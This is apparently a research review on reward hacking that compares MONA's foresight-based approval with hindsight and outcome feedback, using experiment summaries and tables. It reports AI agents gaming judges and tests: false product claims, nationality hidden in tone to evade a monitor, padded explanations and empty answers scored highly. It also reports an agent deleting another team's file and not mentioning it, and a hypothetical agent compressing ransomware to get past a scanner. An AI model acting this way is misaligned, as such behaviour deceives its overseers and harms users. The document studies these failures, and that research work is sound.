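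A judge's ability to predict results therefore limits what the agent can learn about which ideas to pursue. Suppose an agent has to choose between two ideas, only one of which will succeed. If it chooses at random, it is right half the time. If a judge can pick the successful idea 65 percent of the time, an agent that fully learns the judge's preferences will also be right 65 percent of the time. It gains 15 of the 50 percentage points between guessing and perfect choice.

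Using a judge accounts for only part of the other 35 points, because an agent trained on the results of past experiments also has to choose new ones before knowing how they will turn out. If that agent learns to pick the better idea 75 percent of the time, the competitiveness gap is 10 points, and the remaining 25 reflect uncertainty that neither kind of training has removed. To estimate the gap, researchers need to know how well the judge predicts experimental results and how much better an agent could become by learning from results directly.

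The loss is probably smaller for the design of a study than for the choice of topic. A good control group makes a study more informative whether or not the treatment works, and a judge can recognise one before the study is run. But a rubric can also reward plans that only look thorough. Han and colleagues guarded against this in programming by measuring how much each plan helped. A developer can't measure this for a study plan without running the study.

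Some research is entirely computational, so an agent can do it and a program can grade the result. Rajan tested the graders in Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks whose results include fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. An AI agent with up to an hour for each task tried to get incorrect work accepted, and failed on all 61 tasks it finished. When Rajan put errors into correct results for 40 tasks, 35 graders rejected every clearly wrong version. One of the others accepted a map in which every value was 34 percent too high.

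Researchers could use tasks like these to test research planning directly. They could train one copy of an agent on the graders' results and another on a judge's marks for its plans, and have the same model carry out both agents' plans. Comparing the agents' success on new tasks would show how much less the second had learned.

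## Should the judge be shown simulated consequences?

A judge who can't wait for the real outcome can have a language model simulate what would probably follow from the agent's answer, then read the simulation before scoring the answer. Two groups have tested this kind of hindsight feedback and disagree about whether to use it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that judges should see simulated consequences, because feedback based on judges' own forecasts rewards answers that merely sound helpful. Farquhar and colleagues argue against showing them because an agent can learn to influence the simulation.

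### A shop assistant that learned to please

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers of an online shop. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or nothing. The chatbot sees a table of the products' features, but the customer doesn't. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

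A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played both the customer and the judge. It talked to two stores' chatbots and chose the service it preferred, either without seeing any consequences ("immediate feedback") or after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement ("partial hindsight"). The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot.

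| Feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. Customers were still almost perfectly satisfied with the service. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't. Hindsight largely corrected this, even when the simulator was no more capable than the chatbot. The researchers found the same pattern with a Llama 3 chatbot, and when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

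They also tested two Llama 3 chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight, on 200 people who each received a shopping scenario and a requirement. Right after the conversation, participants rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5 respectively. After participants learned whether their product was suitable, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether participants chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23 percent for the hindsight chatbot. True utility averaged −0.16 and 0.43. The study covered only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

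A theorem in the same paper describes how much hindsight a judge needs. If the judge sees N further steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when the judge sees no further steps, about 1.1 when it sees 20 and about 0.05 when it sees 50. The bound covers only consequences after the simulation stops and assumes that the steps the judge sees are accurate.

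The shop experiment changed both the information the judge had and when it gave its score. A judge with access to the product table could have caught a false claim about 8K resolution immediately, without simulating a purchase. The results show that a judge needs the relevant facts, but not that simulated consequences are the best way to supply them.

Partial hindsight also left the chatbot some room to mislead. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. Because the chatbot had steered the customer to that model, hindsight showed the judge that it had adjustable racks but showed nothing about the cheaper one.

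### When the agent can steer the simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this problem by modifying their loan task. In the original task, MONA had produced an agent that ignored nationality. In the variant, a fixed model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The optimisation horizon was still one step.

The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the reward fell, as it had under ordinary training. Summaries from the ordinarily trained agent show how tone can convey nationality. The agent described the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as very low, but warned that an English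 applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income.

The agent no longer had an incentive to set up its own next step, but it still had an incentive to set up that step for another model that took it in a simulation.

This conflicts with the central assumption of *RLHS*. Liang and colleagues accept that a simulator will make mistakes, but argue that the agent has no incentive to exploit them if the simulated outcomes don't depend on what it wrote. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. That works in the shop, where the conversation affects which television the customer buys but not the television's resolution. But a simulated loan decision has to depend on the summary, because the decision-maker sees nothing else.

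The two experiments also differ in how they scored the outcome. The shop's simulated customer learned whether the product was suitable, which is what the researchers cared about. The loan task rewarded decisions that matched labels constructed to follow nationality, so a more accurate simulation of that reward would have taught the agent to discriminate more effectively.

Farquhar and colleagues reply to *RLHS*. They classify an answer that merely pleases the judge as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to keep feedback based on foresight and deal with pleasing answers in other ways, such as with tools that help the judge check the agent's work.

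### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six designs between a pure forecast and a replay of the real episode. They expect that the more approval depends on what the agent achieves, the more reward the agent will earn and the weaker the protection against cheating will be.

The table lists the designs from safest to least safe and applies each to the invoice agent's plan B, which must exceed plan A's 0.60 to be approved.

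| How the judge arrives at its approval | Approval for plan B | What the agent can learn | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task itself | 0.34 | Steps that the judge could build on | None |
| Imagines the agent finishing the task | Up to 0.86 if the judge knows the agent's ability | Plans the judge understands but couldn't carry out | Little, since the judge must still see why a step helps |
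| Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or prediction market | Near 0.86 if the forecaster is good | Plans that only the forecaster understands | The forecaster may expect a cheat to pay off without reporting it |
| Finishes the task itself in a simulator | 0.34 | Steps whose benefits the judge would otherwise have missed | The agent can nudge the judge into completing a cheat |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | 0.86 | Almost anything that works in the simulator | Only cheats that the simulator can't reproduce go unrewarded |
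| Has the agent finish the real task | 0.86 | Anything ordinary training could teach | All of it |

Giving up safety doesn't always increase capability. A judge that finishes the task itself in a simulator discovers its mistakes about the world, but still gives plan B only 0.34 because it is bad at the follow-up. A judge that correctly predicts the agent's ability would approve plan B without a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues expect that imagining the agent finishing the task will often be the right choice, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

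A better forecaster can weaken the protection. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly predict that it will earn a high reward. They would have no reason to mention the hint, so the judge would approve the summary without understanding why it was likely to succeed.

*RLHS* comes closest to the design in which the judge finishes the task in a simulator, because a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice. The loan experiment with a fixed decision-maker tests the same design. No published experiment compares all six designs. Heath tested learned judges in a pilot in the camera gridworld but leaves both simulator designs to future work.

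### How much can an agent learn from a simulation?

Farquhar and colleagues note that if the agent itself finishes the task in a simulator, a developer could equally well use ordinary reinforcement learning there. Several groups have done this, and their comparisons with training in the real environment indicate how much capability the design could recover.

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer questions using a language model that made up search results in place of a real search engine. The table gives the average accuracy of 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agents on seven sets of questions. Every agent used Google in the test.

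| Search engine during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.8% |
| 3B simulator | 30.5% |
| 7B simulator | 33.5% |
| 14B simulator | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

Training with the smallest simulator produced about 10 percent less gain than training with Google, and training with the larger ones produced at least as much. The 14-billion-parameter simulator's advantage seems to come from a feature Google lacks, which let the researchers make searches harder as training went on by returning less useful results. When they kept the share of unhelpful results constant, accuracy was 32.6 percent, about the same as with Google.

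These agents were still learning from known outcomes, because an answer key supplied the reward and the simulator's prompt contained the correct answer. The experiment shows that an agent can practise searching in a simulated web, but not that a simulator can replace the answer key.

DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, comes closer to a predicted-outcome reward. An 8-billion-parameter model predicts what the agent will see after each action and whether the agent has completed the task. The table averages six comparisons for each set of tasks, covering three agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters and two training algorithms.

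| Tasks | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

The gap was small in WebShop, but in ALFWorld the agent trained in simulation did worse in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 8.8 points. The WebArena result favours simulation, but the real sites are poorly suited to training because they cannot be reset reliably. The paper also describes success rates there as "exceeding 30%", although its results range from 9.1 to 14.5 percent.

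Two features of DreamGym complicate the comparison. The simulator was trained on recordings of real runs, so real outcomes influenced training even when the agent took no steps in the real environment. DreamGym also generated new tasks of suitable difficulty. Without these tasks, the success rate in one WebShop experiment fell from 63.9 to 57.3 percent, below that of all six agents trained in the real environment. The extra tasks may therefore have hidden a larger loss from the simulation itself.

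Simulators seem to need a lot of information about the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Training a 35-billion-parameter agent in a plain simulation of software tools lowered its score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 percent and raised it on another from 21.5 to 24.6 percent. The scores reached 36.1 and 33.8 percent when the simulator also received instructions specifying the hidden state of the environment, errors to introduce, and the result that would count as success. On search tasks, an agent trained in a similarly controlled simulation scored 50.3 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for one trained with a live search engine.

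The search agents learned in invented worlds, where they couldn't answer from memory. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) builds such worlds without a language model, using simple rules to generate fictional articles and questions about them. Agents trained on these also improved at real searches, often more than agents trained on real data. A simulation can evidently teach a general skill like searching even if none of its facts are true.

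A judge relying on simulated consequences needs more accuracy than that, because its verdict depends on what this particular action would do. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading models as simulators and found that they did much worse when an action changed the environment than when it didn't. For the invoice agent, a simulator might correctly display a list of records but lose track of which ones the agent had moved, the detail Plan B depends on.

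### A task that would test both arguments

Both groups can be right about the cases they studied. Hindsight feedback removes the reward for a pleasing answer, as long as the agent can't influence the evidence the judge sees later. Foresight feedback removes the reward for a plan that corrupts later evidence, if the judge can tell whether each step is good when the agent takes it. Neither experiment let the agent cheat in both ways, so neither can show which works better overall.

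In a modified version of the shop, the agent would first write a checklist for the customer to use when the product arrives, and then recommend a product. It could cheat in a single step by making false claims about the product, or over two steps by writing a checklist that almost any product would pass. The product table would supply the true utility, which would never be used in training.

Researchers would train copies of the same agent with a horizon of one and different kinds of approval:

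- a forecast from a judge without the product table
- a forecast from a judge with the table
- a score given after a simulated customer has bought the product and used the checklist
- a score given after the agent has finished the task in the simulator

Another copy would receive ordinary training on the checklist results. All of them would need the same number of episodes and several runs each.

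If Liang and colleagues are right, the agent trained with the judge without the table will learn to make false claims, and simulated consequences will reduce them. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, an agent trained on simulated consequences will learn to write easy checklists. The judge with the table is the most useful condition for interpreting *RLHS*. If the agent trained with that judge is as honest as those trained on simulated consequences, hindsight probably helped in the original experiment because of the facts it revealed.

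To measure lost capability, the researchers could include requests whose best solution looks wrong at first, such as a cheap television that meets the requirement only with a particular adapter. An agent trained on forecasts would probably learn to avoid that television if the judge didn't expect the combination to work, while a good simulation would show that it works. The difference in true utility on these requests between agents trained with and without simulation would show how much is lost when the judge can't see the consequences.

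## Where does exploitation appear when outcomes no longer set the reward?

In the proposed shop experiment, a one-step horizon and foresight-only feedback would remove the later reward for writing an easy checklist. But the agent earns the reward for a false product claim in the same step it makes the claim, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove that reward.

Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step when the high reward depends on at least two steps that would not have earned it separately. MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

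An agent can still exploit a reward that it earns in a single step. For example, if a user believes something false and gives higher ratings to answers that agree, a chatbot earns its reward as soon as it agrees. In the write-tests-then-code experiment, the agent could hard-code the answers by writing a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected output. MONA still rewards the code step for passing tests, so it would reinforce this program. However, the length penalty would reduce the reward by 0.4 for ten input-output pairs of 20 characters each, so hard-coding would earn more only if a real solution was longer or the agent couldn't find one.

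Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on developers keeping each step small enough for the judge to evaluate accurately. They imagine an agent that is supposed to make money using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training penalises the agent each time it is caught, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns nothing extra unless the judge sees a reason for it. But the agent could still fool the judge in a single step by offering a plausible reason, such as smaller attachments.

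### People misled by the models they rated

People can be fooled in this way even when they are trying to catch mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model on predicted human ratings. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for competition problems.

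For the questions, the researchers used reward models trained on people's ratings, one built for this task and another based on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in their pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. Passing those tests is strictly an observed outcome, but it approximates how a person in a hurry would judge the program.

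The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table compares their judgements of the models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
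| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. In the first row, people ended up judging less accurately than if they had flipped a coin.

The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the model had learned to write wrong programs that passed those tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on testing. When defending wrong answers to the questions, the trained model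 invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Here it did little better than guessing.

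These models are small and old by current standards, and people given hours instead of minutes might have caught more errors. The experiment still shows that asking people to check an agent's work may not reveal that the agent has learned to exploit their judgement.

### Step scores that reward almost nothing

Process reward models (PRMs) can be much easier to fool than people. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 problems using only a PRM's scores as the reward, and repeated this with a second PRM.

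The Skywork PRM, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. The researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 3 to 4 percent, or about one of the 30 problems. The agent had learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM checks each solution step for mistakes, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The agent had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. This sentence scored well because it contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistakes.

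PURE also uses the lowest score, to stop an agent from gaining by adding steps. Here, using the lowest score rewarded the agent for leaving out all the steps, although PURE's check of the final answer would have given this sentence no credit.

To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained agent's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

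(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43 percent

The other 57 percent came from content that the PRM scored more highly, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because accuracy stayed close to zero during training. The 43 percent figure applies only to the Skywork run, since the agent trained with the Qwen PRM had no reasoning left to rephrase.

The experiment doesn't measure a competitiveness gap, because the researchers didn't train a copy of the model on the answer key. AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so training on the key might not have helped much either. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model of the same size on easier problems, replacing the answer check with a PRM lowered its score by 3 to 15 percentage points, but the agent still solved many problems.

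*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found other weaknesses in other PRMs, in tests that didn't involve training an agent. Some were sensitive to the order of the steps, while others gave higher scores to solutions with redundant steps.

### When the true quality is known exactly

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which researchers can measure exactly how far a judge's scores are from the truth, which they can't do in most tasks that need a judge. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the target. The model must explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out the smallest sets of features that guarantee each decision.

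The program measures an explanation's precision P, the share of named features that mattered, and its recall R, the share of a smallest sufficient set that it named. Apart from small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the quality of the explanation is

2PR / (P + R)

Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that names exactly those three has a quality of 1. If it also names five irrelevant features, its precision drops to 3/8 and its recall stays at 1, so its quality is only 0.55. A judge that checks whether the named features are enough to guarantee the decision gives both explanations full marks.

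Copies of a 4-billion-parameter model were trained for 150 steps with different rewards, then each was tested on 96 explanations involving rules it hadn't seen. Quality before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Reward | Final quality | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 0.838 and 0.905 | 0 |
| Exact quality, but a language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 0.090 |
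| Exact quality, but with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0.143 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 0.132 |
| Whether the named features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 | 0.208 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 | 0.504 |

Training on the exact reward raised quality to an average of about 0.871. The agent whose judge checked only for sufficiency learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the run that ended with a true quality of 0.667, the judge gave it an average score of 0.940.

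Rewarding only the right decision taught the model almost nothing. It nearly always stated the decision correctly, so every attempt in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal. A small model that fails every attempt at a hard mathematics problem also gets no signal, because its rewards are all the same too. Even a completely accurate outcome check can therefore fail to improve the reasons an agent gives.

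**Selection error** is the probability that a judge prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. A judge that ignores the reasons gives most explanations the same score, so its selection error is about 0.5. A judge that scores every explanation 0.2 too low has a selection error of zero and does no harm, because training uses only the differences between scores in a group. Judges working from rules with one rule missing came close to this case. Their scores were much too low, but the agents they trained finished at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as agents trained on the exact reward.

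Selection error doesn't explain all the damage. The researchers found that lenient judges, which overrate explanations on average, did more harm than strict ones with the same selection error. If s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that provided any signal, the loss of quality compared with the exact reward was approximately

1.81 × s × u for lenient judges
0.77 × s × u for strict judges

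With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the loss is about 0.18 under a lenient judge and about 0.08 under a strict one. A lenient judge rewards a particular bad habit, such as padding, so the agent can keep doing more of it. A strict judge fails to reward some good explanations, which wastes training but doesn't encourage a bad habit.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the judge that checked only for sufficiency again reduced quality in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Lenient judges still did more damage than stricter ones, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10. With the second model, the loss grew from 0.017 to 0.087 when the researchers prepared it better before reinforcement learning. A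 more competent agent may therefore be better at exploiting the same judge.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it had the easy task of identifying which features an explanation named. The exact program then decided whether they were the right ones. The result also comes from a single run. It shows that a language model can read explanations well enough to supply part of a reward, but it doesn't show that the model can judge whether the reasons are correct.

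Padding was also hard to notice when the models explained 80 decisions made by real access policies, which none of the models had trained on. The padded explanations had the highest combined score, 0.779, although their precision was among the lowest. Naming nearly every feature raised the combined score on these policies. A developer comparing only the combined scores would have chosen the model that had learned to exploit its judge.

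### Which flaws an agent finds

The agent in that experiment already named five or six of the ten features on average before the lenient judge scored it. Some of its explanations were therefore padded from the start, and it didn't have to discover padding. Lyu and colleagues found that, with judges that compare an answer with the correct one, an agent likewise exploits a flaw only if it already produces the relevant kind of answer and the judge accepts it. Multiplying how often the agent produces such answers by how often the judge accepts them predicts which flaw the agent exploits first better than the judge's error rate alone does.

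To show that both rates matter, the researchers controlled how often the agent produced each kind of empty answer, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, they mixed 14 kinds into the examples that the 1.5-billion-parameter agent learned to imitate. Each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the kinds from one agent to the next, so that an answer common in one agent was rare in another.

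Six additional runs included only two kinds of planted empty answer. In each run, the agent produced one kind more often, but the judge accepted the other more often. The product of the two rates correctly predicted which kind the agent would exploit first in all six runs. The judge's error rate alone gave the wrong prediction in four runs, and the agent's production rate alone gave the wrong prediction in the other two.

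The researchers also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one kind of empty answer, to test what happens when a developer fixes one flaw. Before training, they recorded which flaw they expected the agent to exploit next, and they were right in three of the four runs. In the two runs where the rule blocked the answer that the agent had originally exploited first, the agent began exploiting another flaw only 10 and 20 training steps later. Fixing flaws one at a time may therefore gain a developer very little time.

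The product predicts only what the agent exploits first. In several runs, the agent later switched to an answer it had produced less often at first but that the judge accepted more reliably. Once most attempts in a group use the same trick, they earn similar rewards, and only a trick that works more often earns noticeably more.

Many runs showed no exploitation at all:

- None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, compared with 12 of the 21 on hard problems with planted answers.
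- None of the three control runs without planted answers led to exploitation.
- Agents never exploited xVerify, a small judge built for comparing answers, which accepted each kind of empty answer on at most 0.4 percent of problems.
- Planting more empty answers seemed to make exploitation more likely, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The training algorithm explains much of the difference between hard and easy problems. In a group of eight attempts where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted attempt receives an advantage of

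√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one attempt, that attempt's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each one's advantage is 0.54. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, correct solutions also earn rewards, so training reinforces the empty answer less. This may also help explain why PRM training failed so badly on AIME problems, where the agent produced few correct solutions to reinforce.

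The one failed prediction among the runs with a blocked flaw has a similar explanation. The judge accepted the predicted answer on 30 percent of problems, but it already accepted 26 percent of the agent's answers overall. The trick was rewarded only slightly more often than an average attempt, so training put little pressure on the agent to use it.

The experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary training because, in the control runs without planting, a model of this size produced empty answers too rarely to learn from them within 300 steps. The method predicts which known flaw an agent will exploit, but it can't predict tricks that nobody has listed, and a larger agent may produce more of those.

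### Cheating against outcome checks

All of these judges could see the correct answer, so comparing an agent's work with a known outcome does not always prevent exploitation. Agents also cheat when a program does the checking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. The agents were not trained during the experiment, so they needed only to know how the check worked or to see an example.

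The most recent comparison of leading agents, published by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

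Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

These rates can't show whether training on outcomes causes more cheating than training on a judge's forecasts, because developers often use both. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 with answer checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness. The models in the tracker also differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could affect how often they cheat.

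Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test:

- **Instructions.** Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent without a warning and 8.5 percent with the strictest one, although the warnings made four models cheat more.
- **Difficulty and opportunity.** Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in text-based games and found an average rate of 17.2 percent across 12 models. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. The average was 34.8 percent when they could exploit a bug in the game, but only 3.8 percent when they could tamper with an opponent's instructions.
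- **Detection.** AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its capability tests. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

Gray Swan also tests for flattery, which is closer than task cheating to exploiting a judge. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent for flattery and 18.6 percent for cheating on tasks. These similar figures don't show that the two kinds of reward are equally easy to exploit, because the tests use different scenarios and neither shows which training produced the behaviour.

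Experiments that change the reward during training are more informative, but they use small models. Weak programming tests did almost no harm to Zhang's agent, while weak judges badly harmed an agent of the same size and family in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* This suggests that a weak judge can do more damage than weak tests, but one agent wrote programs and the other solved word problems, and neither experiment compared the two kinds of reward on the same task.

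## When is the loss worth accepting?

An agent can learn to cheat under either kind of reward, so a developer has to weigh the drawbacks of each. Training on outcomes lets an agent learn useful and harmful strategies that no judge would have approved in advance. Training only on a judge's foresight, with a short horizon, prevents the agent from learning many strategies of both kinds. Farquhar and colleagues write that the choice depends on how much good or harm such strategies could do and how likely the agent is to learn each kind.

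Put as an inequality, giving up outcomes is worthwhile if

chance of a harmful strategy × share missed × harm + cost of observing outcomes > chance of a useful strategy × benefit

The "share missed" is the fraction of harmful strategies that nobody catches in time. Suppose the company with the unpaid invoices expects training on outcomes to teach its agent one strategy that a judge would have rejected. The strategy has a 90 percent chance of being useful, which would save $100,000, and a 10 percent chance of being harmful. A harmful strategy, such as marking disputed invoices as settled, costs $2 million if nobody catches it in time. The company's checks miss 20 percent of harmful strategies. The expected benefit is 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $2 million = $40,000, so the company should train on outcomes. The table changes one circumstance at a time.

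| Circumstance | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Cost of observing outcomes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $90,000 | $40,000 | Negligible | Outcomes |
| Checks miss 80% of harmful strategies | $90,000 | $160,000 | Negligible | Foresight |
| An unnoticed failure costs $20 million | $90,000 | $400,000 | Negligible | Foresight |
| Results take months, so the agent is a tenth as likely to learn either kind of strategy | $9,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 | Foresight |

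In the last row, slow results reduce the harm as much as the benefit, and foresight is the better choice only because waiting takes so long. Forecasting world events is an example, since nobody can score a forecast against the outcome until the outcome is known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training such an agent with a judge that isn't given the answer and is instructed not to guess it. The judge scores each item on a rubric 0, 1 or 2, according to whether the agent's probabilities follow from the evidence it found. The judge therefore bases its approval on something other than expected consequences, which Shah thought possible and Ngo doubted.

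The share of failures that the checks miss is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody records a failure they don't notice. A developer can plant known cheats and count how many the checks catch. If the checks catch all 50 planted cheats, the developer can be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than about 6 percent of cheats like those. But training may produce different kinds of cheats. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that even passing unit tests is only a stand-in for working code.

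The inequality should also count only the harm that foresight would prevent, which excludes single-step cheating such as the shop assistant's false claims. If a check is quick and almost impossible to fool, as when a computer checks a formal proof, there is little harm to prevent and no reason to accept any loss.

### What MONA's designers advise

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current agents with MONA. They thought those agents were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of capability, and recommended better monitoring first. Their advice assumes that people can detect reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking causes a catastrophe.

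The researchers expect that assumption to fail as agents become more capable, especially once models seem able to copy themselves to other computers. People may not recognise some kinds of cheating, and they may be unable to correct an agent that is running in too many places or that resists correction. The researchers write that MONA "may be necessary (but not sufficient)" at that point.

The MONA paper considers the loss worth accepting when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. It compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The agent may keep the behaviour and lose only the signs that the monitor recognises. After the loan experiment, in which the ordinarily trained agent hid nationality in its summaries, the paper concludes that developers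 of present-day systems should not combine a monitor's score with full-horizon training unless they can accept an agent that hides its reasoning.

Shah gave readers of the blog post the same advice, adding that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time. That is now out of date, since leading agents cheat on ordinary tasks at rates from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. But these figures include only detected cheating, so they don't show that detection has stopped working. None of MONA's designers appears to have published a revised recommendation.

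*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that correcting rewards will eventually fail, because developers fix flaws by hand while the optimisation pressure on those rewards grows exponentially. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues give this some support on a small scale, since blocking one flaw in a judge sometimes gained very little time. They don't show that the same would happen if a developer retrained the judge or changed the task.

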